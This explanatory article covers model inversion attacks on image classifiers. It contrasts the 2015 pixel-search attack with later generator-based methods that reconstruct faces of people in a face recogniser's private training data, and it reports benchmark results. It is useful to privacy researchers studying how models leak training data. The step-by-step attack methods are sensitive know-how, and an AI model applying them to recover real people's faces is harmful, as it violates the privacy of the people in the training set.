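# Why classic model inversion fails on deep networks while generative reconstruction succeeds

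## What model inversion is and how the classic attack works

Model inversion is a privacy attack in which someone with access to a trained model, but not its training data, uses the model to reconstruct what those data looked like. The usual example is a face recogniser. A company trains a network on photographs of its employees so that it can name the person in a new photograph. The training photographs stay on the company's servers. An attacker who obtains the network and knows one employee's name then tries to produce a picture of that employee's face.

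The first model inversion attack on face recognisers, from 2015, started with a blank image and changed its pixels step by step until the network gave the chosen name a high score. Against a very simple network, it produced faces that strangers could match to the right person. Against deep networks, it tends to produce images that look like noise to people, even though the network assigns them to the target with high confidence. Later generative attacks search among the images that an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, can make, and they recover much more convincing faces. Researchers disagree about why the two methods' results differ so much. The answer matters for privacy because a failed attack could mean either that the network contains little information about its training images or that the attacker searched for that information badly.

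### The parts of an attack

The network under attack, called the target model, is an image classifier. It takes an image's pixel brightness values and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. In a face recogniser, each class is one person. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The private data are the images the owner trained the model on. Public data are other images of the same kind that an attacker can collect, such as faces from the web.

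Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model's scores depart from the correct labels. The gradient gives how fast the loss rises or falls when each weight changes slightly, and gradient descent uses it to take many small steps that lower the loss. An inversion attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image's pixels instead, using the gradient with respect to the image. It minimizes an identity loss, which is low when the target model assigns the image to the chosen person.

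How much of this the attacker can compute depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and parameters and can calculate exact gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sends in images and reads the scores. With label-only access, the attacker gets just the predicted label for each image.

A high score does not guarantee a sensible picture. An adversarial example is an input to which a model gives a confident answer that a person would reject, such as static that a classifier labels an aeroplane. One common way to make one is to start from an ordinary photograph and follow the gradient until the label changes. *Robust or Private?* (2019) describes basic pixel inversion as very similar; the main difference is that it starts from a blank image.

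An attacker can guard against such results with an image prior, meaning knowledge of which images are plausible, held before consulting the target model. In their survey of the field, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, write the general problem as a search for the image x that minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ R(x)

where f is the target model, y the chosen class, L the identity loss, R a penalty on implausible images and λ the weight of that penalty. R can be as crude as a charge for large jumps between neighbouring pixels. A far richer prior is a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into a realistic image. In classic inversion the attacker changes the pixels directly. In generative inversion the attacker changes the latent vector, and every candidate is an image that the generator can produce.

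Zhou and colleagues define model inversion broadly, as an attack that recovers either training data or sensitive characteristics that the model represents. They add that attacks usually recover representative examples and seldom anything like the full training set. A class representative is an image that shows what a person looks like, without copying a particular photograph in the private data as a recovered training record would.

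### Attacks that go by similar names

Membership inference determines whether a record the attacker already has was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a clinical record. If the record was used to train a model tied to one disease, the patient probably has that disease. The paper distinguishes this from model inversion, which neither produces an actual training record nor determines whether a given record was in the training set.

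Model inversion is more often confused with gradient inversion. In federated or collaborative learning, several parties train one model together by exchanging gradients computed on their own data. Someone who intercepts a gradient can search for the input that would have produced it. That gradient comes from a handful of specific images at one moment in training, whereas a model inversion attacker has only the finished model. Researchers do not use the two names consistently. *Beyond Gradients* (2022), for instance, uses "gradient-based model inversion" for an attack by one member of a training consortium on another. Its finding that larger models generally give worse reconstructions is therefore about gradient inversion, though it could be mistaken for evidence about model inversion on deep networks.

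### From drug doses to faces

Model inversion began in medicine, when *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied a linear model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's age, height, other medicines and variants of two genes. Correct doses can differ tenfold between patients, and the genes account for a good part of the difference. The private data came from 2,644 patients.

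The attacker in this study has the model, knows one patient's stable dose and some background facts, and wants to infer the patient's genotype. For each variant of the gene, the attacker fills in every possible candidate record, runs the model on it, and checks how close the predicted dose is to the real one. The attacker also weights each candidate by how common its attributes are in the population, then picks the variant with the greatest total weight. This method identified the right variant up to 22 percentage points more often than guessing from population frequencies alone, which was right 36% of the time. Accuracy was only about 4% higher for patients in the training set than for others, so most of what the attacker gained came from the general relationship between warfarin and genes.

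An attacker can try every possibility for a gene with three variants, but not for a face image with 10,304 pixels, each with a continuous range of brightness. For such images, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) used optimisation instead. Face-recognition services commonly return a numerical score with the name, and the attacker can use that score to check whether a small change to the image was an improvement.

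### The 2015 attack on face recognisers

Their algorithm, MI-Face, defines the loss of an image as one minus the target person's score. An optional extra term can add side information, such as a blurred photograph of the victim, but it is zero for plain reconstruction. The search starts from an all-zero image. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the image, and applies a clean-up function to the result. The loop runs for at most 5,000 steps and ends early if the loss has not improved over the last 100 or reaches a set threshold. (The paper gives that threshold as a loss of 0.99, which would end the search almost at once; it presumably means a score of 0.99.) The attacker keeps the image with the lowest loss.

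The faces came from the AT&T Laboratories Cambridge database, which holds ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people under varying light and expression. Fredrikson and colleagues trained three classifiers on seven photographs of each person and used the other three for validation. Softmax regression has no hidden layers. It computes one weighted sum of the pixels per person and converts the 40 sums into scores. The multilayer perceptron adds a layer of hidden units between the pixels and the scores, and each unit computes its own weighted sum of all the pixels. The third classifier stacks two denoising autoencoder layers below the output. An autoencoder learns to compress its input into a shorter code and to restore the input from it.

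| | Softmax regression | Perceptron | Denoising autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | none | one (3,000 units) | two (1,000 and 300 units) |
| Classification error | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Mean time per attack | 1.4 seconds | about 22 minutes | about 12 minutes |
| Mean number of steps | 5.6 | 3,096 | 4,729 |
| Look of the result | sharp, recognisable features | faint outline of the features | considerably blurrier |

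The clean-up function did nothing for the first two networks but did a good deal for the autoencoder, where the attacker searched the codes of the first layer instead of pixels. At every step, the function decoded the current code into an image, applied a denoising filter and then a sharpening filter, and encoded the image again. Fredrikson and colleagues found that this removed substantial noise and brought out recognisable features. The label "pixel search" therefore fits the 2015 attack only in part, because on the deepest of its three networks the attack already used a latent space and a hand-made image prior. The faces it produced from that network were still the blurriest of the three.

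The researchers tested the reconstructions by asking online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to match each one to one of five photographs or to answer that the person was not among them. The target was among the five in 80% of trials. The target's photograph came from the validation set, so workers had to recognise the person rather than spot a copied training image. For softmax regression, workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall and picked the right face in up to 87% of cases when the target was present. The often-quoted figure of nearly 95% applies only to "skilled" workers, whom the researchers selected for having done at least five of these tasks with at least 75% accuracy, so it makes the attack look more successful than it was with workers overall. For the perceptron and the autoencoder, the paper plots the rates without giving the numbers. It reports that the results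 for every network were at least twice as good as random choice, which succeeds about 17% of the time with six possible answers.

The more accurate the classifier, the worse its pictures were. Three small networks on one data set are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more than depth, but the decline that later work found on deep networks is already visible here.

These results assume white-box access. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel in turn, which takes roughly 20,600 queries per step. This attack took about a minute against softmax regression and gave images that looked identical to the white-box ones. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that reconstructing a single face from either of the other networks would take 50 to 80 days. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made the softmax reconstruction unrecognisable, although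 the researchers did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

### Why a one-layer model gives way

Softmax regression has one weight per pixel for each person, so anyone who has the model can display a person's weights as a picture. The mathematics of the attack shows why that picture resembles the person.

Write x for the image, as a list of pixel values, and w_k for the list of weights that belongs to person k. The product w_k · x multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. The score p_c of the target person c is exp(w_c · x) divided by the sum of exp(w_k · x) over all persons k. Taking logarithms gives

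log p_c = w_c · x − log Σ_k exp(w_k · x)

The attacker wants to know how this changes with the pixels. Differentiating with respect to x turns the first term into w_c and the second into an average of all the weight lists, in which each person counts in proportion to their current score:

gradient of log p_c = w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k

Each step of the attack therefore adds a multiple of the target's weight picture to the image and subtracts a weighted average of everyone's. MI-Face uses p_c rather than log p_c, but the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. As p_c approaches 1, the average approaches w_c, the difference shrinks towards zero and the search converges. Log p_c also has no false peaks where a search could get stuck, which helps explain why the attack on softmax regression needed fewer than six steps on average.

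It remains to see what the weights contain. The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression* course notes derive the training rule. For a training image x with known label, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to w_k is

(y_k − f_k) x

where y_k is 1 if the image shows person k and 0 otherwise, and f_k is the score that the model currently gives to k. This is a number times the image. The number is positive for photographs of k and negative for photographs of anyone else, and it is small wherever the model is already nearly right. If training starts from weights of zero, every w_k is at all times a weighted sum of training images, with k's own photographs added and other people's subtracted. The attack adds up multiples of these weights, beginning from a black image, so what it returns is a weighted sum of training images as well. A random starting point for the weights would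 lay a fixed pattern of noise over the sum.

As a toy example of the blend, suppose images have four pixels and there are two people, Anna and Ben, with two photographs each. The first pixel shows a white wall behind everybody, the second Anna's pale fringe, the third Ben's white beard, and the fourth a glare on Anna's glasses that appears in only one of her photographs. White is 1 and black is 0.

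| | Wall | Fringe | Beard | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, photograph 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna, photograph 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben, photograph 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, photograph 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anna's weights after one training step | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Reconstruction of Anna | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With all weights at zero, the model gives both people a score of one half for every image. One training step over all four photographs, with a step size of 1, adds half of each of Anna's photographs to her weights and subtracts half of each of Ben's. The wall cancels out, the fringe gets a weight of 1, the beard −1 and the glare 0.5. Ben's weights are the same with the signs reversed.

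The attacker now starts with a black image and targets Anna. Both scores are again one half, so the average of the two weight lists is zero and the gradient equals Anna's weights. One step of size 1 makes the beard pixel negative, so it is set to black, which gives the last row of the table. The model gives this image a score of 0.92 for Anna, higher than the 0.88 it gives her first real photograph.

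The reconstruction has Anna's fringe and lacks Ben's beard, so someone who knew both would recognise her. But it matches neither of her photographs. The glare is at half strength because it appears in only one of the two. The wall is missing because it was in all four photographs and didn't help tell Anna and Ben apart, so it left no trace in the weights. Further training would change how much each photograph contributes, since images the model already classifies well contribute less, but it could only add more multiples of the same four photographs to the weights.

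Even a cleverer attacker generally could not undo the blend and recover the separate photographs, because the weights of a linear model do not hold enough information. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Even if the trained model reproduces every label exactly, this gives only one linear equation for each pair of training image and output, while there is one unknown for each pair of training image and pixel. For a data set of the size that Fredrikson and colleagues used, with 280 training images, 40 outputs and 10,304 pixels, that means 11,200 equations for nearly 2.9 million unknowns. The classic attack extracts a class representative from a one-layer model, and the result is recognisable because, as Shokri and colleagues point out, every image in the class shows the same person.

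### What changes with hidden layers

In a network with one hidden layer between the pixels and the scores, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through a nonlinear function. The class weights now apply to the hidden units' outputs. The difference w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k still appears in the gradient, but its entries now correspond to hidden units instead of pixels, so they don't form an image. To get the gradient for the pixels, the attacker multiplies each entry by the slope of that unit's function at the current image and by the unit's pixel weights, then sums over all units.

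This sum still contains the training photographs. In a fully connected network, where every hidden unit takes in every pixel, each training step adds a multiple of a training image to the unit's pixel weights. But the photographs are no longer sorted by person. In the one-layer model, the target's photographs entered w_c with a plus sign and everyone else's with a minus sign. A hidden unit contributes to the scores of many people at once, so a photograph of the target may enter its weights with either sign. The slopes also vary with the image, so the proportions of the blend shift during the search, and there is no longer a guarantee against false peaks. Training also has to start from random weights, because hidden units with identical starting weights would receive identical updates and never diverge. Part of that random pattern can remain in the final weights as noise.

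The search can still recover traces of an average face, such as the faint outline it produced from the 2015 perceptron. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) ran the same kind of search on fully connected networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). From many random starting images, the search mostly arrived at similar, blurry results, which the paper says are probably class averages.

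The argument fails at an earlier step for convolutional networks, long the standard design for images. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and the training update for each filter is a sum of small patches from all positions in all images. Each filter has fewer weights than a photograph has pixels, so it can't be a blend of whole photographs. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) also cites this weight sharing as a reason reconstruction from convolutional networks is harder.

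Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) gave an early demonstration of the classic attack failing on a convolutional network (CNN) in *Deep Models Under the GAN*. They trained the network on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, then ran the attack of Fredrikson and colleagues on it once for each digit from 0 to 9. The network was small by later standards, with two convolutional layers and 5×5 filters. The attack produced no clear digits, and because it used exact gradients, estimation error cannot explain the failure. They wrote that inversion "works well for MLP [multilayer perceptron] networks but clearly fails with CNNs". Their evidence is a row of images, without a score or a test on human judges, but handwritten digits are easy to recognise.

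Shokri and colleagues had already obtained unrecognisable images from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, but they explained them differently: a class such as "bird" or "truck" contains many dissimilar objects, whose average looks like nothing in particular. This is surely part of the reason for the CIFAR-10 results, where their best image, the truck, vaguely resembled the class average. But it does not fit the results on MNIST digits. Shokri and colleagues note that all members of an MNIST class look very similar, so their average should be legible, and the same kind of search does return blurry averages from fully connected networks. Together, the experiments point to the network's architecture as a cause alongside the variety within a class, though they come from separate papers with different training set-ups.

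By 2019 this pattern was widely accepted. *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (2019) opens by noting that inversion had succeeded mostly against shallow linear models and usually gave unrecognisable results on deep ones. In *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) attribute the decline to deeper and wider networks and to more complex data such as colour images, two changes that tended to occur together. The failure reported by Hitaj and colleagues is the more informative of the early ones because it occurred on simple data, small grey images of digits.

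They did not conclude that their network was safe. They wrote that it contained relevant information, but that following the gradients might lead to a region of the input space that does not represent the data, as happens with adversarial examples. A generator they trained against the same kind of network did produce legible digits. The generator had an advantage in this comparison because it had access to the classifier throughout training, while the inversion attack had only the finished model.

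## How generative reconstruction works and how much better it scores

An attacker can also use a generator against a network that has already been trained. In *The Secret Revealer*, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), the attacker has white-box access to a trained face recogniser and a collection of public photographs of other people. The attacker trains a generator on these photographs, then searches for a latent vector that produces an image the target model assigns to the chosen person. This was the first attack of its kind on deep classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with the classic attack on the same networks.

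### Learning what faces look like

The generator is one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks with opposed training goals. The generator G turns a latent vector z into an image G(z). The discriminator D turns an image into a single number. Training raises that number for real photographs and lowers it for generated images, and it also adjusts the generator so that its images get higher numbers. Zhang and colleagues use a variant called the Wasserstein GAN, whose objective is

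min_G max_D E_x[D(x)] − E_z[D(G(z))]

where E_x is the average over public photographs and E_z the average over random latent vectors. The difference stays small only if the discriminator cannot separate generated images from real ones. This term keeps the generator from producing static or smears.

A generator could pass that test and still be useless for an attack. The target model computes its scores from features, the outputs F(x) of the layers below the last one. If every generated face had nearly the same features, the target model would give them all nearly the same scores, and the search would have nothing to choose between. A second term, the diversity loss, guards against this. For pairs of random latent vectors z₁ and z₂, it is the average of

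‖F(G(z₁)) − F(G(z₂))‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

which is large when different latent vectors give faces that look different to the target model. Training minimises the Wasserstein objective minus 0.5 times this quantity. The generator therefore already depends a little on the network under attack, although it never receives a private photograph.

### Searching for one person

With the generator trained, the attacker looks for the latent vector that minimises

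L_prior(z) + λ L_id(z)

with L_prior(z) = −D(G(z)) and L_id(z) = −log C(G(z)), where C(G(z)) is the target model's score for the chosen person. At each step the generator produces a face, the target model scores it, and the attacker computes how the loss would change with each pixel and, from that, with each latent number. The classic attack could adjust each of the 12,288 colour values in a 64 by 64 image separately. Here a change in one latent number alters many pixels at once.

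Without the identity loss, the search would produce a realistic face that matches no particular person. The prior loss discourages the search from drifting away from typical latent vectors, which give good images, towards unusual ones that give distorted faces. The attack therefore applies the image prior twice, through the generator, which limits the possible images, and through the discriminator, which penalises less plausible ones. Zhang and colleagues set the weight λ to 100, ran the search from five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

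### The head-to-head test

The test used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, cropped to the face and reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The private data were 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people. The public data came from the remaining photographs and showed none of those people. The targets were three deep convolutional networks: the standard image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet-152, and the specialised face recogniser face.evoLVe.

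An evaluation classifier, a second network trained on the same private data, scored the reconstructions. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that it assigned to the targeted person. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which that person was among its five highest-scoring identities. The evaluation classifier was itself a face.evoLVe network and identified real photographs of the 1,000 people with 96% accuracy.

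| Target model | Classic attack | Generative attack | Classic, top-5 | Generative, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 28% | 0% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 44% | 1% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 46% | 1% | 76% |

The classic attack's images were meaningless patterns, yet the target networks assigned them to the right people. A generator that produced realistic faces without using the target network also scored 0%, so realism alone does not explain the result. The paper's headline gain of "about 75%" is the difference in top-5 scores for face.evoLVe, in percentage points.

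Researchers dispute how well such scores measure the recovery of a face, and this test has two limitations of its own. The judge has the same design as the third target, so it may favour images made for that target. The classic attack minimised the identity loss alone, without the denoising and sharpening filters that Fredrikson and colleagues used on their deepest network in 2015, so the test compares a rich image prior with none at all.

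Other measurements in the paper also favor the generative reconstructions, though by smaller margins. In the judge's feature space, the generative reconstructions were 12 to 19% closer than the classic ones to the nearest private photograph of the person. A separate classifier checked visible attributes such as sex. The generative images matched the person's recorded sex 74% of the time and the classic images 47%, which is about chance because the sexes are roughly balanced in the data.

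An attacker may also have a damaged photograph of the victim. When the middle of the face was hidden, the generator took the visible part as an extra input, and the attack scored 78 to 82%, compared with 9 to 14% for the classic attack started from the same photograph. Some of that success comes from the visible part of the photograph, so these higher scores are weaker evidence of how much the target model leaks.

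In 2015, the more accurate classifiers gave worse pictures. The ranking of the three targets reverses that pattern, and Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate networks were generally easier to attack. They also proved a version of this finding for an idealised attacker: the more a model's predictions depend on the sensitive features, the closer the attacker can come to the true distribution of those features.

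### Digits and X-rays

The classic attack scored above zero on two other kinds of image. For MNIST, the target network classified the digits 5 to 9, and the generator learned from the digits 0 to 4. The classic attack scored 40% and the generative attack 80%. For chest X-rays, the private data had seven disease labels and the public data had other labels. The classic attack scored 14% and the generative attack 71%.

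The X-ray figure is weak evidence for the classic attack, because random guessing among seven labels is right 14% of the time. The 40% on digits is above chance whether the judge chose among five digits or ten. That is surprising, because Hitaj and colleagues had obtained no clear digits from a similar network. The attack may have worked better here, or the judge may have correctly classified some images that a person could not read, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

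The generative result on digits was also fragile. Chen, Kahla and colleagues repeated the test in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* with the digits swapped, so that 0 to 4 were private and 5 to 9 were public. The same attack scored 8%. When reconstructing a 0, it tended to produce a legible 6, the closest shape its generator had learned. The target model gave the 6 a high score for 0 because it had been trained only on 0 to 4, but the judge had been trained on all ten digits and classified it as a 6.

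### Generators fitted to the target

Chen and colleagues traced such errors to a generator that had learned about images in general but too little about the target's classes. Their attack, KED-MI, first runs every public image through the target model and records the model's scores for all the private classes. The discriminator must then both reproduce those scores and separate real images from generated ones. This pushes the generator to keep the details that matter to the target model, such as the features that make some strangers resemble a person in the private data. Another loss term favours generated images that the target model classifies confidently, as it would its own training photographs.

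KED-MI's second change is to search for a bell-shaped distribution of latent vectors instead of a single vector. It adjusts the distribution's centre and width until samples from it score well on average, so an isolated point with an unusually high score has little effect. With VGG16 as the target, the fitted generator alone raised attack accuracy from 21% to 43%, the distribution alone raised it to 47%, and the two together raised it to 72%. The full attack scored 81% on both ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe. Accuracy was again measured with a face.evoLVe network. KED-MI also recovered the digit 0 using a generator trained only on the digits 5 to 9.

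*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea with a method called PLG-MI. For each person in the private data, the attacker picks the 30 public photographs with the highest score for that person. If the person is a young blond man, most of the 30 will show young blond men, though a viewer can still easily tell them from him. The attacker then trains a class-conditional generator, which takes a class number along with the latent vector and learns to produce faces like the 30 for that class. The search for one person therefore no longer has to cover everyone's faces. With a face.evoLVe judge, PLG-MI scored 97% on VGG16, 100% on ResNet-152 and 99% on face.evoLVe.

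### Losses that stop working too soon

Part of that gain came from a different identity loss. The loss of Zhang and colleagues, −log of the target's score, is the standard cross-entropy loss for training classifiers. It works on the logits, the raw numbers o that the last layer computes before the model converts them into scores between 0 and 1. Its derivative with respect to the chosen person's logit is

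p_c − 1

where p_c is the current score. At a score of 0.99, the push towards a better image is already down to a hundredth of its maximum. A search that starts from an unsuitable face can reach a high score after a few superficial changes and then stall, with most of the original face intact.

PLG-MI replaces this with a max-margin loss,

−o_c + max_{j≠c} o_j

which compares the chosen person's logit with that of the strongest rival. Its derivatives are −1 and +1 however high the score is, so the push never fades. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, solved the same problem with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance:

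arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the list of logits, scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, and v is a list with 0.9999 for the chosen person and 0 for everyone else. Because v has a length close to 1, one factor in the denominator is close to zero, and the distance stays steep as u approaches v. On a network trained on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 actors, switching back to cross-entropy lowered the attack's accuracy from 94% to 76%, measured with an Inception-v3 network.

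Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, objected to cross-entropy for a further reason. It can fall because the chosen person's logit rises or because everybody else's logits fall, and an image that merely resembles no one else need not resemble the target. Their loss drops the rivals altogether:

−h · w_c + λ‖h − h_reg‖²

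In this formula, h denotes the image's features just before the last layer and w_c denotes the weights for the chosen person, so h · w_c is that person's logit. The second term keeps the features near typical values, which the attacker estimates from public images. Without it, the search could lower the loss just by making all the features larger.

With this loss and the same type of generator, the score of Zhang and colleagues' attack rose from 31% to 79% on ResNet-152, from 27% to 62% on face.evoLVe and from 19% to 70% on VGG16. The modest scores of 2019 therefore reflected a poor search objective as much as any limit of the generator, and they understated how much an attack could recover from the target models.

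### Realistic faces of the wrong person

A generator can still produce adversarial examples. Struppek and colleagues show three generated images that look quite different from the targeted person and from one another, yet each scores close to 1.0. When the researchers cropped and resized the images at random, these scores fell to nearly zero, while the scores of good reconstructions barely changed. Their attack therefore applies random crops during the search, then keeps the 50 of 200 candidates with the highest average score over 100 random crops. The attacker can do this with the target model alone. Without the final selection, accuracy on the FaceScrub network fell from 94% to 80%.

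Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a reconstruction fits accidents of one network's parameters instead of the person's appearance, which they call overfitting. They took 1,500 KED-MI reconstructions that they had made with ResNet-152 and ran them through a VGG16 network trained on the same people. For 27% of the images, the identity loss was low on ResNet-152 but high on VGG16.

In their remedy, model augmentation, the attacker makes imperfect copies of the target by training a few networks of other designs on public images to reproduce its outputs. The attacker then searches for a face that the target and all the copies assign to the chosen person. The target's quirks tend not to carry over to the copies. LOMMA, which combines the new loss with the copies, raised KED-MI's score from 81 to 93% on face.evoLVe and that of the attack by Zhang and colleagues from 27 to 82%, again with a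 face.evoLVe judge. This put the older attack, which uses a plainer generator, about level with unimproved KED-MI.

### When public and private images differ

In most of these tests, the public and private photographs came from the same collection. A real attacker would more likely have pictures with different crops, lighting and backgrounds. When Yuan and colleagues trained generators on FaceScrub to attack VGG16 on CelebA, KED-MI scored 5% and PLG-MI scored 55%.

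The Plug and Play attack of Struppek and colleagues uses StyleGAN2, a high-quality face generator, instead of training a generator for each target. Versions of StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 varied portraits from Flickr, are publicly available. StyleGAN2 first converts the latent vector into an intermediate code in which features such as hair and age are less entangled, and the attack searches over that code. The attacker crops each generated portrait to resemble the target's training images before scoring it. Against a ResNet-18 network trained on FaceScrub, with an Inception-v3 judge and FFHQ as the public data, Plug and Play scored 88%, compared with 13% for the attack of Zhang and colleagues and 6% for KED-MI.

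Plug and Play also omits the discriminator penalty, which Zhang and colleagues used to keep the search among plausible faces. Struppek and colleagues reasoned that the penalty would hold the images close to the public photographs when they need to move towards the private ones. Restoring it cut accuracy from 94% to 79%, while the measured realism of the images improved slightly.

Some faces cannot be produced from any input code, even with a good generator. To produce them, *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces IF-GMI, an attack that also changes values inside the generator. A generator builds an image in successive blocks, with the early ones setting pose and face shape and the later ones adding finer detail. IF-GMI first optimises the input code, then adjusts the values passed between blocks, keeping them within a fixed distance of where they started.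 With the FFHQ generator, it scored only slightly higher than Plug and Play, 97.9% against 96.2%, for ResNet-18 on FaceScrub, evaluated with Inception-v3. With a generator trained on MetFaces, 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum, it scored 94.9% against 62.8%.

Qiu and colleagues warn that searching through too many blocks may fit the target model's quirks and produce unrealistic images. The classic attack fails in the same way, and the problem returns as the search gets closer to the pixels. They chose the number of blocks by the judge's accuracy on ten classes, which a real attacker would not know. In October 2026, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* still tested its networks with Plug and Play and IF-GMI, both using the FFHQ generator.

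PPDG-MI (Zhou et al., 2024) retrains the generator during the attack. It keeps reconstructions whose predicted label is stable, treats them as stand-ins for private photographs and trains the generator to produce more images like them. Repeating this moves the generator's output from the public faces towards the private ones. AlignMI (2025) averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the image, without changing the generator.

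### Diffusion models as priors

Searching a GAN's latent space can also make its images worse. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that PLG-MI's latent vectors drifted away from the distribution on which the generator was trained during an attack, and that the images deteriorated as the target model's scores rose.

The Diff-MI attack uses a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the noise that someone has added to an image. The attacker fits it to the target model much as in PLG-MI, with public lookalikes for each class. The attacker then changes the candidate image directly to minimise the identity loss plus a second term, which measures how badly the diffusion model predicts random noise added to that image. This error is small for plausible images of the chosen class and large for others. Like the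 classic attack, Diff-MI searches over pixels rather than latent vectors, but it replaces the crude image prior with a learned one.

With face.evoLVe as the judge, the attack scored 93 to 97% on the three CelebA targets, slightly below PLG-MI's 97 to nearly 100%, but its images were about 20% better by a standard measure of realism. The attack finishes with projected gradient descent on the target model's output, a technique best known for making adversarial examples, so its accuracy should be measured with a judge that the same changes to an image can't fool.

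### Attacks without gradients

All the attacks described so far need white-box access. The classic attack was very slow when it had to estimate gradients from scores, but a latent vector is easier to search because it has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels. Zhou and colleagues describe several black-box attacks. MIRROR (2022) treats latent vectors as a population, keeps those whose faces score best, and combines and mutates them over many generations. RLBMI (2023) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to move through the latent space, using the target's scores as its reward. SMILE (2025) first builds a substitute for the target model to find good starting points, which reduces the number of queries.

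An attacker with label-only access has no score to improve. BREP-MI (2022) samples latent vectors on a sphere around the current one and checks which of their images still get the chosen label. If all of them do, it enlarges the sphere; otherwise it moves away from those that do not. This moves the search from the boundary of the class towards its interior, where images are more typical of the person. LOKT (2023) instead uses the labels to train substitute networks that the attacker has full access to, and runs a white-box attack on those. Access to the target network's gradients makes the generative attack more efficient but is not essential.

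### How far the scores can be compared

Each of these papers reports that its own attack is the best or close to it, but the test conditions differ. The table below combines two comparisons. Li and colleagues attacked VGG16 on CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels, with a face.evoLVe judge. Qiu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 on FaceScrub, with higher-resolution generators and an Inception-v3 judge. A dash means the comparison did not include that attack.

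| Attack | Li: public CelebA | Li: FFHQ | Qiu: FFHQ | Qiu: MetFaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 23% | 8% | 13% | 4% |
| The same with LOMMA | – | – | 83% | 16% |
| KED-MI | 63% | 34% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Plug and Play | – | 20% | 96% | 63% |
| PLG-MI | 97% | 87% | 76% | 44% |
| Diff-MI | 93% | 78% | – | – |
| IF-GMI | – | – | 98% | 95% |

Plug and Play scores far below PLG-MI in one comparison and far above it in the other. Image size seems to explain much of this reversal. Plug and Play was designed for large images, and its score recovered to 77% when Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-152 at 224 by 224 pixels. Qiu and colleagues had to add layers to the generators of KED-MI and PLG-MI, which were built for 64 by 64 images. An attack's score therefore also depends on the target model, the public data, the resolution and how success is judged.

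Later tests of the original generative attack also produced lower scores. Chen, Yuan, Nguyen and Li, each with colleagues, reran Zhang and colleagues' attack on the same three types of network, using public images from CelebA. They obtained 19 to 23% on VGG16 (originally 28%), 31 to 36% on ResNet-152 (originally 44%) and 27 to 31% on face.evoLVe (originally 46%). One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues kept only the attempt with the lowest identity loss out of five, while Chen and colleagues averaged over all five. The classic attack's 0% on faces has not been rechecked in this way, because the later papers compare generative attacks only with one another. That figure comes from the 2019 test of the attack in its most basic form.

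## The view that pixel search fails for want of an image prior

Zhang and colleagues attributed the classic attack's 0% result to its objective, which includes the target model's score but nothing about what photographs look like. Static with a high score therefore counts as a complete success. On this view, the network contains a good deal of information about the target's face, but the attacker lacks the general knowledge of faces needed to extract it.

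### The argument from Bayes' rule

Write p_f(y|x) for the score that the target model gives person y on image x. Write p(x) for the prior probability of the image, meaning how likely a photograph is to look like x before anyone consults the model. Bayes' rule combines the two into the probability that x is a picture of y:

p_f(x|y) ∝ p_f(y|x) · p(x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the most probable image is the one that maximises

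log p_f(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term is the usual identity loss with its sign reversed, and the second is the image prior. Classic inversion keeps only the first, which amounts to treating every possible array of pixels as equally likely to be a photograph.

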